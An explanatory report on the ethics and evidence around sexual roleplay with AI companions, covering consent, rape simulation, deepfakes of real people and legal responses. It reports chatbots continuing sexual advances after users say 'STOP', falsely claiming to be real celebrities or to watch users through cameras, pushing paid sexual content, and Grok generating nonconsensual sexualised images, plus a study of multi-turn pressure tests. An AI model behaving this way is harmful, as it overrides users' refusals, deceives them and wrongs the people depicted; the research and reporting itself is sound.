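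The hopeful version faces a commercial obstacle. A machine that can consent must also be able to refuse, so a company that sold it as a partner would risk disappointing customers. The company could design the machine to always want to say yes, but that brings back the doubt about whether its consent is voluntary. People do not choose all the causes of their desires either, but parents do not normally design a child's desires in order to sell access to the child.

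Some developers have taken small precautions without claiming to know whether their models are moral patients. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, in case the models' welfare matters. The user can still open a new chat. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. The policy doesn't explain this rule, which appears in a list that mostly protects people, so it could reflect concern for the models, for users' habits or for both. The word "needless" presumably leaves room for safety testing. Since the same policy prohibits all erotic chats, the rule adds little to its limits on sexual roleplay.

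Such precautions cannot rely much on what a persona says. A character that begs for mercy may be following a story the user requested, and one that agrees eagerly may be following its system prompt. A model's ability to leave the conversation operates outside the story, a little like the safe word that human partners agree on before a scene. But leaving is only weak evidence of what the model wants, because training also affects when it leaves.

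### Acting out a refusal

Sparrow and Mulert both assume that the machine is not a moral patient. On that assumption, nobody suffers if a persona says no and the user carries on. Sparrow argues that the act can still be wrong because of what it represents. The example is a robot in the form of a woman that says no, struggles and shouts that the user is raping her. Sparrow reasons that nobody can rape a robot, so a designer who built in those responses can only have been referring to the rape of a woman.

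Sparrow argues that the meaning of an act, like the meaning of a word, depends on how a community understands it and not on one person's intentions. A user who says he desires the robot as a robot, with no woman in mind, therefore still expresses disrespect for women. Sparrow also argues that regularly enjoying such scenes reveals a cruel and sexist character, even if the user never harms anyone.

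Sparrow's argument leads to a dilemma for designers. If a female robot can refuse, some users will predictably experiment with raping it. If it always consents, it represents a woman who never says no, and the belief that women are always available is part of what feminists call rape culture. Sparrow suggests that designers could avoid both problems by making robots look like machines, so that sex with one represents only sex with a robot. A companion app could similarly offer a persona that is openly an AI, but many customers pay for a character who seems human.

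The argument also needs some adjustment for chatbots because Sparrow assumes female robots and male users. Kieserman and colleagues found that many of the popular personas on Character.AI are young men with power over the character the user plays. A woman who writes herself into a scene with a threatening mafia boss is not acting out an attack on someone else. An observer might see a harmful stereotype in the scene, or a reader of dark romance who has started writing her own. On Sparrow's account, the community would decide what the scene means, and it may well be divided.

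### Fantasy, liberty and role-play between people

Defenders of such scenes say that fantasy is not reality and that enjoying a story about a crime does not mean approving of it. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, because art and literature would be nearly impossible if every imagined act counted as a commitment. But people criticise racist representations as racist, and Sparrow sees no good reason to exempt sexist ones.

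The makers of *No Mercy*, a video game that simulates rape, released it on Steam in March 2025, and bans followed in Australia, Canada and the UK. In an open letter, they compared the game to couples acting out rape scenes at home, and argued that people should be free to do what they like during sex if they harm no one.

Some couples practise consensual non-consent, in which they agree in advance to act out a rape. Mulert cites a survey of 1,440 US college students by Herbenick and colleagues, in which 10% had done some form of it. If a couple may do this, the game's makers can reasonably argue that a player may too, since in both cases everyone who is able to consent has consented.

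Mulert answers that the two differ in structure. In Mulert's view, simulating rape is wrong "pro tanto", meaning wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the wrong, because it disrespects the people whom rape most affects. But partners following good practice negotiate limits beforehand, agree on a safe word, stop when either of them uses it and look after each other afterwards. These practices protect the sexual autonomy that the scene depicts someone violating. Mulert calls this "contextual negation by moral opposition" and argues that it turns the simulation into an expression of respect.

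The surrounding context can remove the wrong only if it opposes the particular wrong that the scene depicts. Mulert imagines a couple, Lilly and Max, who have negotiated every part of a scene in which Lilly plays a real woman whose rape was in the news. Their care for each other does nothing for that woman, so the scene is still wrong. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot persona based on a real person.

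Mulert concludes that using a robot designed for rape simulation is always impermissible, because a solitary user of a machine has no partner to respect. Making the robot negotiate first would not help, because the respect would be simulated but the disrespect would be real. Mulert argues that respect means recognising another being who can make claims on you, while a person can express contempt alone, for example by burning an LGBTQ+ flag.

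Mulert extends the argument to human-machine simulations in general, but the argument is less convincing for some chatbot scenes. A rape survivor might write one to control how it ends. Mulert accepts a similar use in therapy, where a therapist speaks through a realistic avatar of the attacker so that the patient can confront him. The therapist provides the respect that a machine cannot, but the survivor's own purpose may still matter when she is alone. A pro tanto wrong can also be outweighed by other reasons, so the step from "disrespectful" to "always impermissible" needs more support in a case like hers.

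The liberty argument works best against punishing people for private fantasies, but it gives companies less protection. Sparrow points out that building a robot for simulated rape takes a team, money and long, deliberate work, and so expresses contempt for women more strongly than one person's use of it.

### Companions that model consent

Some writers want companions to be able to refuse and to teach people to respect refusal. In *Automating Sexual Injustice*, Bhardwaj (2026) proposes that sex robots should require active communication and consent, and that no user should be able to override a robot's refusal. An auditor could test a product for an override, which would count as a design failure. Bhardwaj also proposes that robots should refuse to simulate any non-consensual scene.

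One objection is that a scripted refusal may teach users to disregard refusal. Bhardwaj reports the legal scholar Gutiu's idea of the "roboticization of consent", in which a voice command can cancel a robot's no, so refusal becomes a temporary state for the user to get past. Sparrow has a similar worry about users who experiment with a robot that refuses. Bhardwaj's firm refusals answer this objection within a single scene, because persistence achieves nothing.

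It is hard to make a refusal final on a companion app. When a persona declines, the user can often ask for another reply, reword the request, rewrite the character or open a different app. Someone who does this every evening is practising how to get round a refusal, even if the app has no built-in way to override one. A developer could make a refusal end the scene for good, though customers who had agreed to a dark story would find that heavy-handed.

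Who appears to be refusing also matters. If Rowan says that he does not feel like it tonight, Dana gets some practice accepting a partner's no, but the app has attributed a wish to software that may not have any. A notice that the company does not allow the scene is more honest but teaches her little about partners. Bhardwaj proposes ways to evaluate such designs but reports no experiment showing that the designs improve anyone's behaviour.

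### Abuse in current chatbots

McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible No More*, sorted the ways that chatbots contribute to violence against women and girls into four overlapping types:

- In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot starts it without particular prompting, as when a companion sends unwanted sexual messages.
- In chatbot-enabled abuse, it helps a user to abuse someone else, for example with advice on stalking.
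- In chatbot-simulated abuse, it acts out abuse with the user, including rape, incest and child sexual abuse.
- In chatbot-normalising abuse, it makes abuse seem acceptable, as when Replika agreed with a user who insulted women.

In chatbot-driven abuse, the chatbot overrides the user's wishes. Chatbot-enabled abuse has a victim outside the conversation. In one US case, a man set up chatbots that posed as a former friend and invited strangers to her home for sex. In simulated abuse, the user has usually asked for the scene, so the objection has to rest on what the scene represents or might lead to. McGlynn and colleagues avoid the word "roleplay" in naming this type because they think "play" makes it sound harmless.

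Roleplay of rape and other sexual abuse is reportedly easy to obtain from chatbots. Chub AI, a character platform with 11.3 million visits in January 2026, offers rape and incest as ready-made categories. The analysis firm Graphika found more than 10,000 chatbots that sexualised minors on character platforms. When the writer Laura Bates introduced a rape scenario on the app EVA AI, the character said no and wrote that it was shuddering, but the conversation continued.

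McGlynn and colleagues use the term "consent-blind roleplay" for roleplay in which the system appears to treat refusal or distress as part of the story rather than as a reason to step in. They attribute it partly to tuning that rewards satisfying users, which favours continuing a scene over interrupting it. A chatbot that continues may be correctly following a fiction that an adult requested, or it may be failing to detect a user's real distress. Human partners use a safe word to distinguish the two, but a chatbot with no equivalent has to guess from the text.

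### Evidence on conduct towards people

McGlynn and colleagues argue that simulated abuse can desensitise users and let them rehearse abuse of women and girls. They present these effects as risks, and they had little research to draw on. They found 2,345 studies in their search, of which 16 dealt with chatbots and violence against women and girls. Twelve of these were academic, and only five were peer reviewed. Six covered only Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. Most of the findings they describe are about what chatbots write, so they cannot show how users later behave.

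The strongest evidence of harm to people outside the chat comes from chatbot-enabled abuse. McGlynn and colleagues cite reporting by the magazine *Futurism* on at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. Some of those users went on to commit harassment, stalking or abuse. But the chatbots contributed by encouraging delusions and grievances, so these cases are not evidence about sexual roleplay.

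Arguments about roleplay itself mostly extrapolate from pornography and video games. Sparrow finds it plausible that simulated rape makes real rape more likely by associating rape with pleasure, much as advertising associates a drink with pleasure. But Sparrow concedes that researchers have studied violent games, films and pornography for decades without reaching agreement. Others argue that acting out a desire with a machine makes a person less likely to act on it with someone else. Mulert judges the evidence for a causal link inconclusive at best.

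Extrapolating from those media to chatbots could overstate or understate the effect. A chatbot scene is interactive and personal, which might make it a more effective rehearsal than a film. But it is usually text, so it lacks the physical realism that some critics of sex robots fear most. Sparrow notes that realism could increase or reduce the harm, since a cartoonish version may make violence look easier and more pleasant than it is.

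Research on role-play between humans does not address the question any more directly. Mulert cites a study by Klement and colleagues in which people who practised BDSM, consensual sex involving power or pain, were less likely to accept myths about rape than college students or online workers. But the BDSM practitioners belonged to communities that insist on negotiation, and their views may have differed from those of the other groups before they joined. Herbenick and colleagues found that students who had tried consensual non-consent were more likely to have experienced recent violence from a partner. Their survey cannot show whether the role-play led to the violence, whether it helped students cope with it, or whether abusive partners pressured them into the role-play.

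The review *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots* classed 40 of 98 publications on sex robots as conceptual, the largest group. A direct test of whether acting out abuse with chatbots affects how people treat their partners would follow people who do this, compare them with similar people who do not, and account for what both groups were like at the start. Such a study would be hard to run. Eskens noted in 2017 that research on whether substitutes reduce harmful sexual behaviour was short of money and willing participants.

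## Real people depicted without their agreement

Rowan is an invented character, so Dana is the only real person in their scenes. Suppose she tells the app to play Tom instead, a colleague she likes, and gives it his name, his job and his habit of apologising too much. Tom is now a depicted person. Dana agrees to every scene, but Tom doesn't know about them. If he found out and objected, his complaint would be against Dana and the company, so saying that a chatbot has no obligations would not answer it.

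### Three ways to depict someone

A user can sexualise a real person by building a persona that imitates them, asking for sexual text about them, or using a chatbot to make sexual images or video of them.

| | What the maker supplies | What the system adds | Who may see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A name, a greeting and a description, sometimes a photograph | Everything the character says, including facts about famous people from the training text | The maker and the provider, or anyone on the service if the persona is public |
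| Text | A name or description and the outline of a scene | The wording, with invented thoughts, desires and acts | The user and the provider, and anyone the user sends it to |
| Image or video | A photograph or a famous name, and an instruction | A realistic scene that no camera recorded | The user and the provider, or the public if the service posts its replies |

Strangers may mistake a public chatbot persona for the real person, which is not a risk with a private story. This was the danger in the US case of chatbots that posed as a man's former friend.

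### Meta's celebrity personas

The best-known personas of this kind appeared on Meta's platforms. Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* (2025) describes dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. Users had made many of them with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three. According to a summary in The Annapurna Express, three chatbots, including two of Swift, recorded over 10 million interactions. That figure counts exchanges, so the number of people was probably much smaller. Meta acknowledged that the chatbots broke its policies and blamed poor enforcement. It deleted about a dozen before Reuters published.

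The chatbots often insisted that they were the real celebrities. Users who believed this could complain of deception, while the celebrities could complain that Meta's software made sexual advances to strangers in their names. A clear "parody" label would address the first complaint but not obviously the second.

Sexual depictions may also wrong people by damaging their reputations. George, writing about US law, argues that realistic sexual deepfakes (AI-made images or recordings of real people) count as defamatory statements of fact because they purport to reveal the truth about someone's body and private life. This argument fits a convincing video better than a labelled persona, which few people would believe.

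Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, doubts that defamation explains the wrong, even when the image is convincing. Defamation has to make a person look depraved or ridiculous, but a fake image of a child being abused plainly wrongs the child without doing either. Benn also rejects privacy as the explanation, because if the original photograph was public and the sexual content is invented, the image reveals nothing private, although it may feel as if it does.

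### The pervert's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case that removes most of the usual explanations, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) discusses it. Someone takes videos that a woman has posted publicly and uses software to put her face into a pornographic video. He knows that she would disapprove. But the technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the result. Öhman argues that three claims about this case are each plausible but cannot all be true:

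1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is normally permissible.
3. When nobody else can see the deepfake and she can never find out, no morally relevant difference separates it from a fantasy.

Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma. The effort of making a deepfake does not resolve it, because an elaborate fantasy is no worse than a simple one and software now automates most of the process.

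Öhman's own answer is that deepfakes, as a social practice, help to reduce women to sexual objects even if no single video does. Benn cites a 2019 count by the security company Deeptrace in which 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those used women's faces. Öhman does not condemn ordinary sexual fantasy as a practice, because it is not tied to one sex in the same way.

Benn is sympathetic to arguments about harm to women as a group but objects that they do not explain the complaint of the particular woman in the video. Under these arguments, Tom would also have little to object to if Dana made such a video of him. Öhman accepts that a single private deepfake, considered in isolation, is no worse than a fantasy, a claim many people wanted to deny.

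Benn's alternative is that making pornography of someone requires that person's consent. The argument begins with ordinary photographs. A couple who have sex in a rented flat have consented to the sex, but a landlord who films them with a hidden camera still wrongs them, because agreeing to an act does not include agreeing to a picture of it. Benn then argues that a picture can be "of" someone in two ways:

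- The person is identifiable in it.
- It has a material connection to her, because it began with light that a camera recorded from her body.

Both connections can survive editing. A landlord who added a colour filter to his hidden recording would still need the couple's consent, and Benn finds no sharp line between a filter and a deepfake. But at some point the connection becomes too weak. If someone used one pixel from a woman's photograph for the skin colour in another image, they would probably not need her consent.

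The original photograph need not be sexual, because a new use can turn a picture into pornography. Benn draws on the philosopher Michael Rea, who noted that the same nude of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography in *Hustler* but was not in *Life*. The new use needs its own consent. In Benn's view, website terms do not provide it, because people rarely read or understand them and nobody can give blanket consent to sexual images in advance.

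This answer gives the depicted person a complaint of her own, whether or not pornography causes harm. But it does not easily distinguish making a picture from fantasising, since a man's fantasy may also begin with a photograph and the woman may be just as recognisable in it. Benn could reply that a fantasy leaves no picture for others to copy or find, but Öhman's case rules out those dangers. Someone who doubts that making a picture matters in itself may still accept Öhman's third claim.

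De Ruiter (2021) argues that a depiction wrongs people when it portrays them in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. She says people should have a fundamental moral right to protection against realistic manipulation of their image and voice, because these are so closely linked to identity. That right would cover a persona with a cloned voice, even without a picture. But taken literally, her argument could also make an impressionist's imitation of a politician wrong, so it needs some exception for satire.

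A more permissive answer gives up the first claim and holds that a deepfake that stays private may be unpleasant without wronging anyone. The wrong, on this view, begins when the maker shares it and so interferes with how others see the person depicted. In practice, a commercial chatbot cannot meet Öhman's conditions, because the company handles the request on its own computers and may keep a copy, so the person depicted always bears some risk. A company therefore has good reason to refuse such requests even if philosophers never settle whether a perfectly private deepfake is wrong.

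### Whether private text wrongs anyone

Dana exchanges messages with a character who has Tom's name and habits, but she has made no picture of him. Benn's argument applies less clearly here, because no photograph of Tom went into the text. Tom is identifiable, but Benn doubts that this is enough by itself. For example, an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill has not made a picture of him.

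But Dana knows Tom and means the character to be him. Benn allows that a wholly synthetic sexual image can wrong someone if its maker intends it to be recognisable. It is not obvious why a sexual story written with the same intention should be different.

The main objection to this step is that it would rule out too much writing. A rule that sexual writing about a real person needs that person's consent would cover diaries, memoirs and letters to a friend about a crush. It would also let a rapist veto a survivor's account of what he did. Few people would accept that, so sexual content and a recognisable subject cannot be enough to make private writing wrong.

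The case that Dana wrongs Tom is weak so long as she keeps the scenes to herself and treats him normally at work. A critic can object that a chatbot differs from a fantasy because the character replies. When the imitation of Tom agrees to a scene, the software produces a yes that only Tom could give. Benn points out that nobody can consent to sex or pornography on another person's behalf, although a proxy may consent to surgery. But an imaginary partner in a fantasy usually says yes too, and the person having the fantasy does not mistake this for permission.

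It could become stronger in several ways. If Dana published the persona, other people would have sexual conversations with an imitation of Tom, and some might contact him. If she sent the text to a colleague, she would humiliate him whether or not anyone believed it. By Mulert's argument, a private scene in which she acted out the rape of a real victim would also be wrong. And if months of willing replies from the persona led her to think the real Tom was interested, her own behaviour could become harmful.

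### Grok's images on X

Images leave less doubt that someone was wronged. The largest known case involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that has an account on Musk's social network, X. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X introduced a feature on 29 December 2025 that let users alter real photographs, including by removing clothes. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so a woman could find a sexualised version of her own picture where her followers could see it.

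The estimate of about 3 million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit. Its researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January and, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. They applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in the period, which gave 3,002,712. They also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results.

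For a random sample of this size, chance would shift the main estimate by only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on about 100 images in the sample. The definition of "sexualised" matters more than sampling error. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains that the term included people in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual positions and bodily fluids. SpaceDaily notes that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the consent of the person pictured. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, with or without consent.

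The New York Times (2026) separately estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts over nine days, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. This is close to CCDH's total for women of almost two million over eleven days. For *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, the newspaper's journalists used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual. They ran both on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand.

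Most of the people pictured were probably not famous. Computer Weekly reports that in a study by the research group AI Forensics, covering Christmas Day to New Year's Day, only 6% of the images showed public figures. The study also found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January. These steps did not end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported an investigation that found explicit deepfakes still on the Grok platform. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

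Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. In Britain, Ofcom (2026), the online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no finding. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts reach some pornography. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

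Ofcom's investigation covers X but not the separate Grok app. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover images a chatbot makes in a one-to-one conversation in the app. A private companion could therefore make an image without being subject to the rules that apply when the same image appears on a social network.

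The European Commission was still investigating X in early December. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

People depicted without their agreement have also gone to court. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok. The case tests whether an AI company is liable for what its system produces.

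### What depicted people suffer

The clearest evidence of harm comes from the people affected. Stall, in *From Consent to Control*, quotes Breeze Liu, who learned from a friend that someone had put her face on pornographic images. Liu describes thinking about how many people had viewed them, and says the shame made her no longer want to live, even though she knew the images were fake. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, call deepfakes misleading evidence of events that never took place. A target may therefore have to persuade an employer or a partner that the events never happened.

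McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) argue that the threat also affects women who have never been targets, because some say less online or stay offline. Testimony can show how severe the harm may be, but not how many depicted people suffer it or how long it lasts. It also comes mainly from people whose images others saw, so it provides little evidence about deepfakes that stay private or about sexual text.

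### Laws on intimate images

Laws against this harm differ in whether they prohibit sharing an image, making it or supplying the tool. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, mainly addresses sharing. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. If that person is an adult, the publication must also be intended to cause harm or actually cause it. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Act does not make it a crime for an adult to create a deepfake of another adult and keep it private.

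McGlynn and Toparlak want the law to cover creation too. They argue that making the image already breaches a woman's sexual autonomy, privacy and dignity, and that free speech is a poor defence because the threat of such images silences women. By 2024 Texas, the Netherlands and the Australian state of Victoria had made creation an offence. In 2025 the UK Parliament passed an offence for England and Wales that covers anyone who makes or requests a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. Elsewhere the law can be uncertain. An article on the fact-checking site BOOM explains that Australia's national offence concerns transmitting sexual material, but that it is unclear whether sending a request to an online AI tool and receiving an image back counts.

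The UK also puts duties on platforms. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The EU has gone further by banning some of the tools. From 2 December 2026, its AI Act prohibits systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person without explicit consent. As Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out, the ban applies to a provider in either of two situations:

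- The system's purpose is to make such material.
- Such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

Because of the second condition, a company that offers a general chatbot cannot escape the ban just by saying that it never intended this use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Businesses that use someone else's system break the ban only if they use it to make such material. The Act does not treat people using AI for personal purposes as deployers, so their conduct is left to national criminal law.

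On 3 December, one day into the EU's ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites, which make fake nudes from ordinary photographs, were still accessible in the EU. That is too soon to judge the ban, but Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule at all when it had yet to enforce the existing ones against X.

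These laws were written for pictures and recordings and give little help to someone depicted only in text. In some US states, a celebrity whose name appears on a flirtatious chatbot may be able to sue over the commercial use of her identity. A private person might rely on defamation or harassment law if others see the text or someone uses it to torment him. If Dana's scenes stay on her phone, Tom probably has no legal claim against her.

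## Unwanted sexual behaviour toward adult users

Unlike Dana, who asked for her scenes with Rowan, some adults report that a companion made sexual advances they had not invited and continued after they refused. Teenagers describe the same thing, according to *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026). Because the conversations are private, researchers have studied the problem through app reviews, screenshots and interviews, and much of this evidence concerns Replika.

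### What Replika's reviewers reported

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika posted on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed 51,730 reviews that were very short or very long, then used a sentiment classifier to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105.

To find relevant complaints, the researchers defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two people labelled 500 reviews by this definition and agreed almost perfectly. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then labelled all 35,105 reviews and flagged 1,040. The researchers read the flagged reviews and removed 240 false alarms, leaving 800. They did not read the unflagged reviews in the same way, so the 800 exclude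 any complaints the model missed.

They then drew up 13 codes, seven for what had happened and six for users' concerns and reactions. A review could receive several codes, so the figures below overlap.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued despite the user's discomfort or refusal | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos of the user | 106 | 13.2% |
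| Sexual advances followed by a subscription offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety controls that did not work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing roleplay | 23 | 2.9% |
| Harassment, with too little detail to say more | 317 | 39.6% |

In 111 reviews, users worried about privacy or about children using the app. In another 39, users had wanted a platonic friend, and in 24 they said sexual behaviour had got in the way of the support they came for. Users preferred an earlier version of Replika in 20 reviews, criticised the company in 21, and said they were minors in 21.

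Reviewers described discomfort, disgust and anger. A few reported panic attacks or sleepless nights, and one who had downloaded the app to help with anxiety called it traumatising. Some were frightened when the chatbot claimed to be watching them through the phone's camera. The researchers think the model probably made this up, but several reviewers concluded that company staff were typing the messages.

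These numbers don't measure how many users had such experiences. Harassment complaints never exceeded 2.97% of a month's reviews, but most people never write a review. Users who enjoyed the flirting had no reason to complain, and some who hated it will have deleted the app without reviewing it. The reviews also contain no reliable information about age or gender.

Replika also switched language models several times during those six years. In early 2023 the company restricted erotic roleplay, and the complaints fell sharply. It restored the feature for some users a month later. In BEUC's more recent test, Replika still flirted without an explicit request, but the tester was posing as a man who wanted a girlfriend.

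### How advances reach people who did not ask

Several reviewers had told Replika what kind of relationship they wanted. One chose the "brother" setting specifically to prevent flirting, but the app flirted anyway. A setting like this probably reaches the model as a line or two of the prompt, which a flirtatious default persona and any tuning the model has had may outweigh. The same can happen in stories. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit user whose non-romantic family story kept turning romantic.

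Users who choose a romantic chatbot have not agreed to every scene it might start. One reviewer paid $5 for Replika's "romantic partner" setting and then complained that the chatbot assaulted them in roleplay.

A chatbot with weak memory can forget a limit that the user has already stated. One reviewer told Replika that they had a boyfriend and wanted only friendship, and got sexual messages the next day. Software that looks up memories by similarity of meaning might easily fail to retrieve "I just want to be friends" when the user is talking about work. Some Character.AI users work around weak memory themselves. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes one user who supplied regular summaries of the story so far, and another who asked how to word a character's description to keep the story free of sex.

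Other users' feedback may also influence how a chatbot treats someone. In 2021 Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the app ran on an in-house model that the company had fine-tuned on user feedback. One reviewer reasoned that if the chatbot learned from conversations, people had turned it into "a big pervert". Namvarpour and colleagues raise a similar possibility. They cite research suggesting that Replika's main users were young men, who are more inclined to start offensive conversations with chatbots, so their feedback may not reflect what other people want. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Character.AI user who suspected instead that the training text included fan fiction about sex with dubious consent, though outsiders cannot test either explanation.

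Sexual upselling is harder to explain as an accident. One reviewer reported that the seventh message was an invitation to view blurred lingerie pictures, because the companion had "missed" them. Others described a blurred photo followed by an offer of a premium plan, and several compared the app to a prostitute. A language model might start flirting without anyone intending it, but someone at the company had to build the picture feature, the blur and the payment screen.

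The timing fits this explanation. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars became able to send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. They peaked in December, when male avatars could send erotic selfies too. But the timing doesn't establish the cause, because monthly counts of reviews can't distinguish the effect of one new feature from that of anything else happening to the app.

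The paywall also blocked some users who did want to talk about sex. One reviewer who needed advice on a partly sexual problem could not raise it without paying, apparently because the app reserved certain keywords for subscribers. Yet the same app could push sexual pictures at someone who wanted a friend.

### When a user says "stop"

Users' screenshots show the conversations that reviews can only describe. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues (not the team that surveyed Character.AI users) collected six years of posts, up to March 2023, from Replika's largest Reddit forum. They used software to extract the text from users' screenshots and sort it by speaker, which produced 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people.

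The researchers read 2,000 excerpts and worked out a taxonomy of 13 harmful behaviours, in six groups:

- harassment and violence (34.3% of the harmful cases);
- relational transgression, such as manipulation or infidelity (25.9%);
- false or misleading information (18.7%);
- verbal abuse and hate (9.4%);
- encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7.4%);
- violations of privacy (4.1%).

GPT-4o then sorted the remaining excerpts. In total, 29.3% were labelled as containing harmful behaviour. GPT-4o may have overcounted, because the human readers found such behaviour in only 22.7% of their random sample.

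Sexual misconduct accounted for 1,678 cases, or 16.3% of the harmful ones and about 5% of all the excerpts. People had chosen the excerpts because they seemed worth posting. Besides unwanted advances to adults, the category includes sexual conversations involving minors and replies that made light of unethical sex.

In one four-message excerpt, Replika writes that it grabs the user by the hair and kisses them. The user types "STOP". Replika asks whether it should stop that, and the user has to say it again, with a row of exclamation marks. The researchers paraphrased their examples to protect users' privacy.

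The question keeps the scene going after a clear refusal, even though it sounds considerate. The excerpt does not show what came before the kiss. The user may have started a romantic scene, which could excuse the first message but not the third.

The model processes "STOP" as another line of the story. In a romance or roleplay, the word is often part of the dialogue, and a teasing "should I?" is a natural reply. A classifier that scans for explicit language would not flag the question. The user's refusal could therefore have no effect even when every component works as designed.

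The provider's main failure was relying on the language model to recognise when a user's "stop" was a real request to stop. Ordinary software could have done this before the message reached the model. Replika had controls for this, including stop phrases and a button for downvoting replies, but some of the 85 complaints about safety controls came from users who had tried them without success. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a safe word that always works, limits that the user sets at the start and the app remembers, and regular checks that the user is comfortable. An agreed word or a separate button would work better than a filter that reacts to every "stop", which would interrupt a scene in which someone stops a car.

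General-purpose safety classifiers are poor at detecting sexual misconduct in companion conversations. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several on conversations sorted by Zhang and colleagues' 13 categories. The researchers scored each classifier from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines how many cases it catches with how many of its alarms are correct. For sexual misconduct, Llama Guard 3 scored 19 and gpt-oss-safeguard 44, while a classifier the researchers had trained on companion conversations scored 64. These scores are rough because the test contained few examples of each category, but low scores are unsurprising, since whether a kiss is misconduct can depend on what the user said several messages earlier.

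The same study offers some evidence about newer models. The researchers had ten language models play companions to simulated users instructed to press for harmful behaviour. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn ones. At seven turns, the rate ranged from about 5% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 58% for Qwen3-32B. These figures cover all 13 categories and come from deliberate pressure, so they do not predict what an ordinary user will encounter. Testing only single replies would miss most of the unsafe conversations, because the model's first reply was safe in 84% of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe.

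### What happens when users complain

In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) asked how long-term users explain the harm they experience and whom they hold responsible. They interviewed 20 adults recruited from Reddit communities about AI companions in November 2025. The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on products including Replika, Nomi, Kindroid and ChatGPT.

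The researchers distinguished between irritation, risk of harm, and harm that had already happened. In the last group, the most pervasive problem was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that users had neither started nor wanted. One participant used a Nomi companion mainly to work through emotions, until it began expressing a sexual fetish that the participant had never mentioned. The participant tried to contact support and tried tricks from Reddit, but neither stopped the behaviour, and the participant deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another participant had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence mid-conversation.

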